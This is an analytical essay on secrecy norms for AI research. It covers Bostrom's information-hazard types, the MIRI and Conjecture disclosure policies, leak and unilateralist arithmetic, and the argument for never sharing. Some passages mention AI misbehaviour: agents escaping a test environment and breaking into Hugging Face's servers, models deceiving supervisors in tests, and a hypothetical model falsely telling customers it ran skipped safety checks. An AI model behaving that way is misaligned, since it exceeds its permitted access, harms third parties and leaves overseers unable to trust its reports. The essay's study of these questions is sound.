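# Infohazard Absolutism in AI Policy and the Political Economy It Leaves Out

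## Information hazards and political economy: the basic ideas

Infohazard absolutism is the position that nobody should ever share information that could make artificial intelligence (AI) more dangerous. "Infohazard" is short for information hazard, a philosopher's term for the risk that true information does harm when it spreads. The position is part of a longer argument about openness in AI research, including what developers should publish and who should decide.

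Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a way to train models for a hundredth of the usual cost. If she publishes it, universities and small firms can build systems they could not afford before, and outside specialists can check the method for flaws. Companies competing to build more powerful AI get the same saving, as does anyone who wants a capable model for fraud or sabotage. She could instead tell only her employer, a government agency, or a few trusted colleagues, or she could tell nobody.

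*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), an essay against the overuse of secrecy among AI safety researchers, discusses almost the same case. It advises someone who really has found a hundredfold speed-up that "in general, you should not share it". So critics and defenders of strict secrecy can agree about the extreme case. They disagree about smaller and less certain discoveries, and about other kinds of information.

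### What counts as an information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that arises when true facts or ideas spread, or could spread, and either do damage themselves or help somebody else to do it. He set aside false information, though it can also do damage.

The definition is easy to misread. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies large-scale risks, notes that some people use the term only for knowledge that harms the person who has it, such as a film spoiler. In the most important cases, the harm falls on others. The group also stresses that a hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. When nobody can give a specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers "potential information hazard", and it advises against applying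 the label to, for example, all biological research.

Bostrom's paper catalogues the harms that information can cause. He did not try to work out how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of the same information. He wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. Calling something an infohazard therefore does not settle whether to publish it.

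He sorted hazards partly by the way information travels, and three of his types come up constantly in arguments about AI.

A **data hazard** is a risk posed by specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with suitable hardware run the model. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that the company feared people would use these models to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news.

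An **idea hazard** needs no such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites a harmless case from mathematics, in which OpenAI reported that it had started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The researcher with the cheap training method has the same problem, because even if she says only that a hundredfold saving exists, her competitors learn that the search is worth the money.

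An **attention hazard** arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. A ranked list of well-known methods for getting round a model's safeguards would save an attacker the work of finding the good ones among countless options, even though it contained nothing new. Public warnings carry some of this risk. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model, kept details of unpatched flaws out of the announcement and began helping defenders repair their systems. People already knew that AI could look for software flaws, but the announcement showed everyone, including attackers, how promising the method had become.

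Silence can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

### Harm to the public and harm to a firm

Bostrom also sorted hazards by their effects. A "competiveness [sic] hazard" is the risk that a competitor obtains information, grows stronger and so weakens "our competitive position". An intellectual property hazard is the special case in which firm B obtains firm A's intellectual property. Both definitions concern harm to a firm. The public may lose nothing, and may gain if competition makes the product cheaper.

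Public and private interests partly overlap here. Bostrom pointed out that if ideas are too easy to steal, companies cannot recover what they spend on research, and whole sectors can suffer. He added in a note that legal protection can also be too strong, in which case easier copying might benefit society.

He used another term, development hazard, for the danger that progress in a field creates regardless of who is ahead. The cheap training method is a development hazard because it could hasten powerful systems that nobody knows how to control. It is also an intellectual property hazard for the researcher's employer. Each hazard is a reason to keep the method secret, and an outsider cannot tell which one led to the secrecy.

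Whether information counts as hazardous depends on whose harm is considered. Bostrom gives the example of a criminal whose whereabouts somebody may report to the police. This is an information hazard for the criminal, but society has no reason to regard it as a risk. Bostrom's catalogue also includes embarrassment, and he remarks that damage to a firm's reputation can cost billions of dollars. A company can therefore truthfully describe an unflattering test result as hazardous information, so anyone who hears the term should ask who would be harmed.

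### Three kinds of AI-relevant information

Discussions of AI secrecy often conflate three kinds of information that have different effects when they spread: capability insights, instructions for misuse, and evidence that a system or company is unsafe.

**Capability insights** make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives a careful argument for withholding them. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. The leader in such a tight race cannot pause without risking its lead. If making a new system safe takes six months after it is otherwise finished, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful team that skips it. The same holds if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

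This is a serious reason to keep capability insights secret, but Bostrom did not think it settled the question. Closer competition also makes it less likely that one small group captures the benefits of advanced AI. He judged the near-term effects of openness to be positive on the whole, and noted that what developers publish long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway.

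**Instructions for misuse** tell a person how to do a particular harmful thing, such as breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing such knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Those who gain most can use the information but could not have discovered it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends mainly on whether a good remedy exists and how easily it can spread.

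The answers vary widely by field. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the repair reaches users automatically, so disclosure after a short delay tends to favour defence. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. Their framework covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of publishing, so they offered it as one input to a decision.

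**Evidence that a system or company is unsafe** includes tests in which a model deceives its supervisors, records of accidents, and news that a developer skipped a check it had promised. Keeping such evidence secret does not reduce the danger, and it withholds the evidence from people who might have dealt with the problem, such as customers, regulators, and other developers whose models have the same fault. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", so long as it does not reveal too much else, and he wanted developers to share information about risks as well. He suggested that outsiders are especially useful because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. An unsafe model may work well for a long time, whereas a lack of capability soon becomes obvious.

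Outside checks seem to be scarce even for work that is already public. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Navaie examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small and had a single reader, and the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. Fear of the consequences may also keep people from disclosing evidence at all. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that without legal protection for those who report, people and companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

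A dispute at OpenAI shows that a general term for secrets can cover different kinds of information. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. It asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, though he regarded that communication as his job. OpenAI disputed the researchers' account and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Its public explanation did not specify whether "sensitive information" meant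 a capability insight, a business secret or evidence about the incident.

It is therefore doubtful that one rule suits all three kinds of information. A ban strict enough to contain instructions for a cyberattack would also suppress the news that a model had carried one out. An absolutist could reply that the kinds come mixed together. A convincing demonstration that a model is dangerous also shows how capable it is, and may show how to reproduce the danger. Where nobody can separate the parts, withholding everything is the only sure way to contain them all. This reply is strong for some documents but weak for a statement that a company did not run a safety test, because such a statement teaches an attacker almost nothing about building or misusing AI.

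### What political economy adds

Political economy is the study of how incentives, competition and power shape what people and institutions do and, in the words of Trinity College Dublin's *Political Economy* page, "who ultimately gains or loses". Here, the relevant people and institutions are those that hold the information.

Frieden (2020), in *The Political Economy of Economic Policy*, explains the approach using American sugar policy. Trade barriers and subsidies make Americans pay two or three times the world price for sugar. This costs consumers $2 billion to $3 billion a year, but spread over 330 million people that is a couple of cents a day each, too little for anyone to lobby over. A few thousand growers depend on the policy for their living, so they organise and usually win. The winners from a better policy could in principle compensate the losers and leave everyone better off,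 but winners dislike paying, and the political fight is over who will win and who will lose.

Critics of infohazard absolutism bring three questions of this type to AI.

A developer that keeps a training method secret gets the whole commercial advantage, while the harm from missing safety information is spread thinly across millions of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the more general point that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that leading firms shape the politics of AI through selective disclosure, and mentions that OpenAI presented its limited release of GPT-4 as a safety imperative. Disclosure can also serve a firm's interests. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". A company's claim that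 information is too dangerous to release is therefore weak evidence that it is, although a company can also profit from withholding something that really is dangerous.

*What will rivals do?* Ding's paper gives the question a mathematical form. A laboratory has found proof that its model is dangerous and can warn the public or stay quiet. A warning lets defenders prepare. It also reaches a competitor, who knows that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects and may infer that it is falling behind. The competitor speeds up its research only if it thinks the chance that the sender is ahead is at least

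*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*<sub>L</sub>) / (*v*<sub>H</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub>)

where *c* is the cost of rushing, *h* is the extra risk that the confirmed danger adds, and *v*<sub>H</sub> and *v*<sub>L</sub> are what rushing is worth if the sender is or is not ahead. Take invented values of 10 for *v*<sub>H</sub>, 2 for *v*<sub>L</sub>, 4 for *c* and 2 for *h*. The threshold is then 50%. Without the confirmed danger it would be 25%, so news of the hazard does restrain the competitor. But if more than half of the laboratories with such findings are ahead, a warning will sometimes set off the acceleration anyway. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from that, and they stay silent more often.

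This result is theoretical, and Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Still, the model supports both the absolutist's worry that even an honest warning can speed up a race and the critic's worry that competition gives companies a reason to hide dangers.

Restricting dangerous information requires someone to judge what is dangerous and choose who may see it, which gives that person power. Bostrom warned in 2011 that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on cultures of secrecy, in which "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". He did not trust scholars to judge alone either, since they are likely to think their own field deserves promotion, and he raised the possibility of involving less prejudiced outsiders. Navaie's proposed code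 for safety research includes a formal procedure for ruling on infohazard claims, which would at least prevent the person making a claim from also ruling on it.

### The status of the label

"Infohazard absolutism" is a descriptive label that people mostly apply to views other than their own, much as Bostrom remarked that hardly anyone calls himself an obscurantist. *Information Hazards*, the introductory entry on the discussion site LessWrong, warns that excessive controls on information have dangers of their own. Convergence Analysis rejects both "Always pursue truth!" and "Never risk it!" as slogans. Even Conjecture, an AI company, conceded when it published its internal secrecy policy that secrecy can hurt productivity.

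An absolute rule can still attract people who do not believe that every secret is worth keeping. Bostrom thought that perhaps the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness was that convenient exceptions would erode the norm. Someone who fears a single catastrophic leak can make a similar argument for strict secrecy, since if researchers may judge each case for themselves, one of them will eventually judge wrongly.

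## Strong and weak versions of the position

A secrecy rule can be absolute in one respect and lenient in another. For example, a company might forbid its staff ever to release a model's weights but let them discuss everything else. Five features are enough to compare most rules: what information the rule covers, whom it keeps out, how long it lasts, who bears the burden of proof, and what exceptions it allows. The strong and weak versions of infohazard absolutism differ as follows.

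| Setting | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any information that could make AI more dangerous | The same, or a narrower class such as capability insights |
| People kept out | Everyone who does not already know | Everyone outside a chosen group, which can grow |
| Duration | Permanent | Until someone makes a good enough case for release |
| Burden of proof | Irrelevant, since no proof would be enough | On whoever wants to share |
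| Exceptions | None, whatever the expected benefit | Cases where the expected benefit is large enough |

The weak version is still a demanding position, because the burden of proof often decides whether work is published. Suppose a researcher has written a paper that might help careless developers, and nobody can estimate how likely that is. The paper will be published if the default is publication and withheld if the default is secrecy.

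How much a policy withholds is separate from how strict it is. A permanent ban on releasing one model's weights is as strict as a rule can be, but it covers only those weights. An organisation that keeps all its research secret by default and releases some of it after review is less strict, but may withhold far more.

### Secrecy by default at MIRI

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, stopped publishing most of its work. Under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", most of its results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results" (MIRI 2018). It expected to base such decisions, usually, on a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called this the "most extreme reaction" Axios had yet seen to worries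 about publishing dangerous research.

By the five settings, however, MIRI's policy was a weak version. It covered most of the institute's research, but MIRI did not claim that most of that research was dangerous. MIRI could still share a finding with selected outsiders, such as other closed safety groups. It foresaw "potentially very long delays", but it also wrote that its findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI to do any good.

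Only part of the reasoning concerned danger. The institute's research aimed at what it called deconfusion, the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Its example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now handle. But a clearer understanding of AI might also help people build it.

MIRI explained the problem with two analogies. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error could be. It doesn't make calculations faster, so an insight of this type would be safe to publish widely. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which its own insights would resemble, so it preferred to wait. It conceded that the worry matters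 less if existing methods are already close to producing human-level AI, because new theory would then have little time to influence them.

MIRI's other reasons for secrecy would hold even if the research were harmless. It was in a hurry, since it expected advanced AI to cause a catastrophe unless someone solved the underlying problems first. It also thought its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists lost nothing by waiting for Maxwell. Secrecy would also help MIRI focus, because explaining early intuitions to a wide audience takes time away from research. MIRI noted that start-up founders often praise working in secret for the same reason, though it did not consider the gain in focus a major reason on its own.

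The most interesting reason for the new policy was freedom to think. When researchers expected to publish, they had shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, possibly including the ideas they most needed. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely in closed rooms and at retreats. The new policy let them tell a colleague about an idea first and assess its danger later, before telling the public. The institute found this useful even when fears about an idea turned out to be silly.

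This argument depends on colleagues talking to one another, which secrecy towards outsiders made easier and the strong version would forbid. The evidence for it consists of reports from people inside MIRI, which adopted the policy, with no comparison group or measure of output. MIRI later wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

MIRI acknowledged that its secrecy policy had drawbacks. It expected more trouble attracting and assessing new researchers, less outside feedback, and more difficulty raising money from donors who could not see the work. It would also be less help to other researchers, and keeping secrets would bring social and practical burdens. Releasing a result late would leave others less time to build on it, and someone else might waste effort rediscovering it. MIRI said that these drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier,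 and that it could now accept them partly because money was less scarce. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step would at least generate data about the effects of such secrecy.

### Secret, private and public at Conjecture

MIRI explained its reasons at length but said little about its procedure. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is mostly procedure, with working rules for employees, interns and collaborators. It covers only direct hazards related to the capabilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. It expressly excludes public-relations and reputational hazards, so on paper a manager could not use it to hide an embarrassing result.

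Conjecture classified its projects as secret, private or public. Only named individuals, who could include outsiders, could know what a secret project contained. Private information could be shared with a less strictly defined group, such as the staff of another safety organisation. Public information could be shared with anyone, though Conjecture still asked for discretion. Where possible, the company classified whole projects rather than single insights, because one large secret is easier to keep track of than a hundred small ones. It accepted that this would also restrict some harmless information.

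Every secret or private project has an access document. For a secret project, it lists everyone who knows about the project and any details the members have agreed to share more widely. The list always includes the "infohazard coordinator", who at the time was Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive. A member who wants to let somebody in speaks to the project leader and then tells the other members, who can object. The coordinator settles disputes and can veto even a unanimous choice.

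Making a project secret is much easier than lifting the secrecy later. Anyone may ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably lead to more capable AI should start as a secret. Every member and the coordinator must agree before a project moves from secret to private. Publishing private information requires the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company, so a single member can block publication.

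Conjecture gave five examples of information that staff should presume hazardous. Three are code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a new theory that leads to such a technique. The other two concern published techniques. Staff must not let outsiders learn that the company has used one to speed up training, or even that it is interested in doing so.

News that a laboratory is trying a published method is an attention hazard, because competitors can learn from it which of the many published methods a competent laboratory thinks worth trying. But if the laboratory keeps this secret, its employees cannot freely discuss the method with the method's inventors, who probably know its faults best.

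The company also wanted to be honest about having secrets. If asked directly, an employee should admit to following a policy that hides things and explain why. But the advice attached to the policy tells employees to avoid implying that infohazards exist and to steer the conversation towards other work. Both instructions are understandable, though an employee at a conference might find it hard to follow both.

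The guidance is clearly milder than the strong version in one respect. Conjecture allowed an employee to discuss an idea without treating it as secret if it would help safety research and had only a small but real chance of making AI more capable, because "a policy should be practical". An employee in doubt should assume that the risk is real and consult the project leader or the coordinator. The strong version makes no exception for small risks, since even a small chance of a catastrophe is a danger.

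Secrecy also wears people down. Most of Conjecture's employees were young immigrants who socialized largely with colleagues, which made it hard to avoid talking about work. The company worried that someone stressed or isolated would be more likely to reveal a secret. It considered adding a trusted confidant to a secret project, who would know its outline but not the details. This would increase the number of people who knew about the project but could still make a leak less likely.

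### The leak arithmetic

Conjecture defended its short lists with a calculation. Suppose each person independently keeps all of the company's secrets with probability *p*. The probability that all *n* people keep them is then *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The company calculated this for thirty people, and the same formula gives the figures for five.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | Chance that all five do | Chance that all thirty do |
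|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

The company concluded that anything it shared with all its staff would leak. However, the starting percentages are illustrative rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that each person keeps or leaks secrets independently. Colleagues with the same training and habits tend to be careful or careless together, which raises the chance that all of them keep quiet. In the extreme case, where either everyone keeps the secrets or everyone leaks, a 95% chance that each person keeps them means a 95% chance that the whole group does.

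Conjecture remarked that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years, but the formula leaves out time. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet for one year, the chance that thirty people all keep quiet for ten years is only about 5%. The formula also leaves out theft. Conjecture designed the policy to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and left protection against spies to other rules.

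This argument is a good reason to tell few people, but a poor reason to tell nobody. If five people each independently have a 99% chance of keeping a secret, adding a sixth lowers the chance that it stays secret from 95.1% to 94.1%. The weak version lets the group weigh the sixth person's help against this added risk, while the strong version always excludes that person, even if they are the one who would notice that the discovery is a mistake.

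The same multiplication applies to permission. If each member of a project is 95% likely to approve a release, and they decide independently, ten members will all approve about 60% of the time and thirty members about 21% of the time. In practice members would persuade one another, so the true figures should be higher. Still, requiring unanimity makes a release harder to approve in a large project than in a small one, even though a large project's secrets are more likely to leak.

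### How far the policies went

Neither organisation held the strong version in full. MIRI restricted what it shared externally so that people could talk freely inside the organisation. Conjecture came closer because it also restricted conversation between colleagues, but it allowed for outside collaborators and eventual publication. In *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture promised to publish faster, even if some of the results were "stupid", with an exception for infohazards. Its staff had come to think that unpublished experiments contained a great deal of knowledge that people ought to share. The company also reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, though it knew of one that had adopted one privately.

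*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, sets out a stricter standard, grading projects on how well they can keep their discoveries to themselves. At the lowest grade, "token", researchers may leave a discovery unpublished, but colleagues object that someone else will publish it in six months anyway. At the next, "improving", a closed group works inside a more open organisation whose leaders approve. A project is "adequate" only if everyone in it accepts secrecy and it limits each piece of information to the members who need it.

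Yudkowsky expected a period of at least a year in which the builders of a powerful system could not yet use it safely to prevent others from causing a catastrophe. Anyone who obtained the code during that year could remove its safeguards and cause the catastrophe at once. Even leaked ideas might let a competitor build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. On those assumptions, almost any leak is intolerable. But even a project he considered adequate would give information to members who need it, because they could not build anything without it.

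### Four test cases

A researcher who finds a way to train models a hundred times faster would keep it from the public under either version. Under the weak version, she would tell a few colleagues or, if she works at Conjecture, at least the coordinator. Under the strong version, she would tell nobody, not even her employer, because nobody else already knows about it. She then could not ask anyone to check her result, although apparent breakthroughs are often errors, or explain to the security team why her files need better protection.

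Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Suppose a researcher has an idea for making a model's reasoning easier to read, but the idea might also show engineers how to make the model more capable. MIRI's researchers would discuss it among themselves and decide later whether to release it. At Conjecture, someone unsure of the risk would investigate the idea as a secret project and could make it public if it proved safe.

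The strong version rules out sharing any idea that might speed up AI, so its scope depends on how small a chance counts as "might". Almost any insight into how AI works could help somebody build it, so if a remote chance is enough, alignment researchers can never build on one another's work. An idea with a 1% chance of speeding up AI and a 30% chance of preventing an accident is treated the same as one with the odds reversed. A defender could reply that the size of the effect does not matter if sharing does more harm than good on average, which it may, because far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. But that argument would justify an exception whenever sharing did more good than harm on average.

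The weak version also has a problem, because somebody has to decide when a chance is small enough. Conjecture left that decision largely to its staff and coordinator. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, the 2023 essay against overusing secrecy, proposed some criteria.

Suppose a popular program for running AI agents has a flaw that lets an agent out of its test environment, and the maker has written a patch. Under the weak version, the maker can easily justify releasing the patch. It might hold back the technical details for a few weeks while users install it. Shevlane and Dafoe found that such a delay tends to favour defenders. Conjecture's policy would not apply, because the flaw is not a capability insight.

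The strong version handles software flaws badly. It forbids the maker from announcing a flaw, because the announcement would help attackers. It also forbids quietly releasing a patch, because attackers can compare the patched program with the old one and work out what changed. The maker would have to leave every user exposed to avoid informing potential attackers. Few security engineers would accept that, and most users wouldn't either.

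Suppose an engineer finds that a model already on sale tells customers it has run safety checks that it skipped. A convincing demonstration could show other people how to produce the same behaviour, so under the strong version the engineer says nothing and customers go on trusting the checks. Even a confidential report to the authorities would break the rule. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a US government task force had ordered the creation of mechanisms for reporting AI incidents, but an engineer who followed the strong version could never use them.

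Under the weak version, the engineer has an obvious case for sharing, since customers can stop relying on the checks and the developer can repair the model. Sharing easily meets MIRI's condition of a specific safety benefit. Conjecture's policy would restrict any capability insight that came with the evidence, but not the embarrassing part. The remaining risk is delay. Conjecture said its approval process takes time and called this "a feature and not a bug". A slow process makes sense for a clever idea raised in casual conversation, but less sense when a fault is misleading customers every day.

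A defender of the strong version could answer that the rule never covered patches or warnings about deception, because they are not dangerous information. But a patch does help some attackers, and a demonstration of deception may help someone reproduce it. Calling them safe means judging that their benefit outweighs their harm, and the strong version excludes that comparison. Its defenders could instead exempt whole categories in advance, such as patches and incident reports, so that no researcher weighs a case alone. This would keep much of the firmness that makes an absolute rule attractive, but whoever drew up the categories would still be weighing benefits against harms, so the result would be a weak version with fixed exceptions.

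## The argument for never sharing, premise by premise

A defender of the strong version can build the case on five premises.

1. Some information about AI could enable a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can undo a publication.
3. Withholding the information keeps it from people who would misuse it.
4. Withholding costs little compared with the catastrophe.
5. The people who hold the information will judge it correctly and guard it well.

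If all five premises are true of a particular discovery, its holder has good reason to stay silent. But the rule covers all information that could make AI more dangerous, and premise 1 concerns only some of it. An absolutist can reply that nobody can pick out the catastrophic discoveries in advance, so the safe course is to treat every candidate as catastrophic.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) partly agree in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They wrote that uncertainty about a hazard's size should usually make people more careful, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They also concluded that information that reduces this uncertainty is therefore very valuable. A rule against sharing would suppress that information too.

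### Could one discovery devastate civilisation?

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the fullest support for premise 1. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

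Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first changes how it governs itself. Three features of the present order create the danger. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. They also cannot reliably cooperate on global problems when vital interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

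Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's altered history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

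Premise 1 can hold even for information that only a modest number of people could apply, provided one success is bad enough. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation probably would not last more than a few years.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false. That is enough for Premise 1, which says only that some information *could* enable a catastrophe. He mentions an AI race in which developers compete to build machines far more intelligent than people. The danger there comes from the incentives of a few powerful organisations rather than from a lone attacker.

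Bostrom writes that censorship "seems to be at best a stopgap measure". In his altered history, Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the secret. If the US government then bans nuclear physics outside its own laboratories, the excluded students and professors will try to guess the danger, and some will guess right. Scientists abroad will discover it independently. A general remedy would require much more effective policing and global governance, and Bostrom leaves open whether the world would be better off with them, all things considered.

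Bostrom notes that if a technology creates a serious risk every month until a defence is ready, delaying it by even one month could matter. He also responds to scientists who say that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. If their work really made no difference to the timing, he argues, it would be a waste of effort. These are good arguments for slowing dangerous work, but they support temporary secrecy better than permanent secrecy, because a delay is useful only if somebody uses the time.

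### Publication is final

Premise 2 is the least controversial of the five. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to improve the long-term future, compiled summaries of the debate on information hazards, which include the remark that revealing a secret is far easier than making published information secret again. The biologist Kevin Esvelt made the same point about his own profession in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), warning that it takes "just one well-meaning scientist" to let dangerous knowledge out for good.

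Esvelt's example was horsepox, a relative of smallpox that a research team had assembled from commercially made fragments of DNA. Specialists already knew that this was possible, because others had built far larger genomes. Most people would not have made the connection until the news coverage explained it. Esvelt followed his own reasoning by omitting citations from a passage on what anyone can find online about deadly viruses, since each new reference makes the material a little easier to find.

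A researcher cannot withdraw a paper once it is published, so if she is unsure whether to share a finding, she has a reason to wait. Waiting lets her decide later, when she may know more. A commitment never to share prevents her from publishing no matter what she learns, so the benefit of keeping the choice open cannot justify it.

Esvelt, who presses premise 2 hardest, still wants scientists to tell a few people about certain virus experiments, and sooner than they do now. He proposed that experts from several fields confidentially review the plans before anyone carried them out. He argued that if others had known of the horsepox project in time, they could have suggested a safer way to get the same benefits, such as assembling a virus of similar size with no especially deadly relative. He had done something similar with his own work on gene drives, which spread engineered changes through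 wild populations. He and his co-authors published only after consulting specialists, who agreed that the method would be hard to misuse because gene drives spread slowly over generations, genetic sequencing easily detects them, and a later gene drive can overwrite them.

### One wrong judgment among ten groups

Premise 2 is more worrying when several groups hold the same information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the case in which every member of a group means well and any one of them can act alone.

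Suppose ten research groups have independently found a dangerous method. Releasing it would do more harm than good, but each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that one particular group stays silent is 95%. The chance that all ten do is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. So the chance that somebody releases the method is about 40%. In general, with *N* groups that each err with probability *p*, it is

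*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

With twenty groups the figure rises to 64%.

This can happen even if no group is selfish, reckless or biased. In the paper's model, each group's estimate of the value of a release is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The average of many such estimates tends to be close to the true value, but the highest tends to be too high, and by more as the number of groups grows. When anyone can act alone, the group with the highest estimate decides for everybody. If the true value is below zero by the size of a typical error, a single group will mistakenly release about 16% of the time, and with four groups the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

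The clearest historical case that Bostrom and colleagues give is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, thinking a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel because it involved secret information. Probably only four governments knew how it worked until the late 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether that was a mistake.

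This is a strong argument for deciding together rather than publishing on one's own judgment. If the ten groups let one group decide for all of them, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 40% to 5%. The paper shows that even an arbitrary rule, such as leaving the decision to the tallest person, would help. If the groups vote and release the method only when at least six are in favour, the chance falls below three in a million, provided their errors are independent. The groups will have read the same papers and will share some blind spots, so the true figure would be higher, but a vote should still do much better than ten separate decisions.

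The groups cannot always talk to one another, because they may not know of each other and asking around may itself give the secret away. For that case, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group imagine how the others would vote and act on the likely result. They also suggest that it could require a larger margin of expected benefit before acting, because if it turns out to be the only group in favour, it has probably overestimated the benefits.

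The same arithmetic counts against a veto, as it did against Conjecture's rule that every member of a project must agree to publication. The paper treats a wrongful veto as the same problem in reverse, and its examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can stop a resolution. The strong version is more extreme than a veto, because if all ten groups follow it, they never make a release, whether harmful or beneficial.

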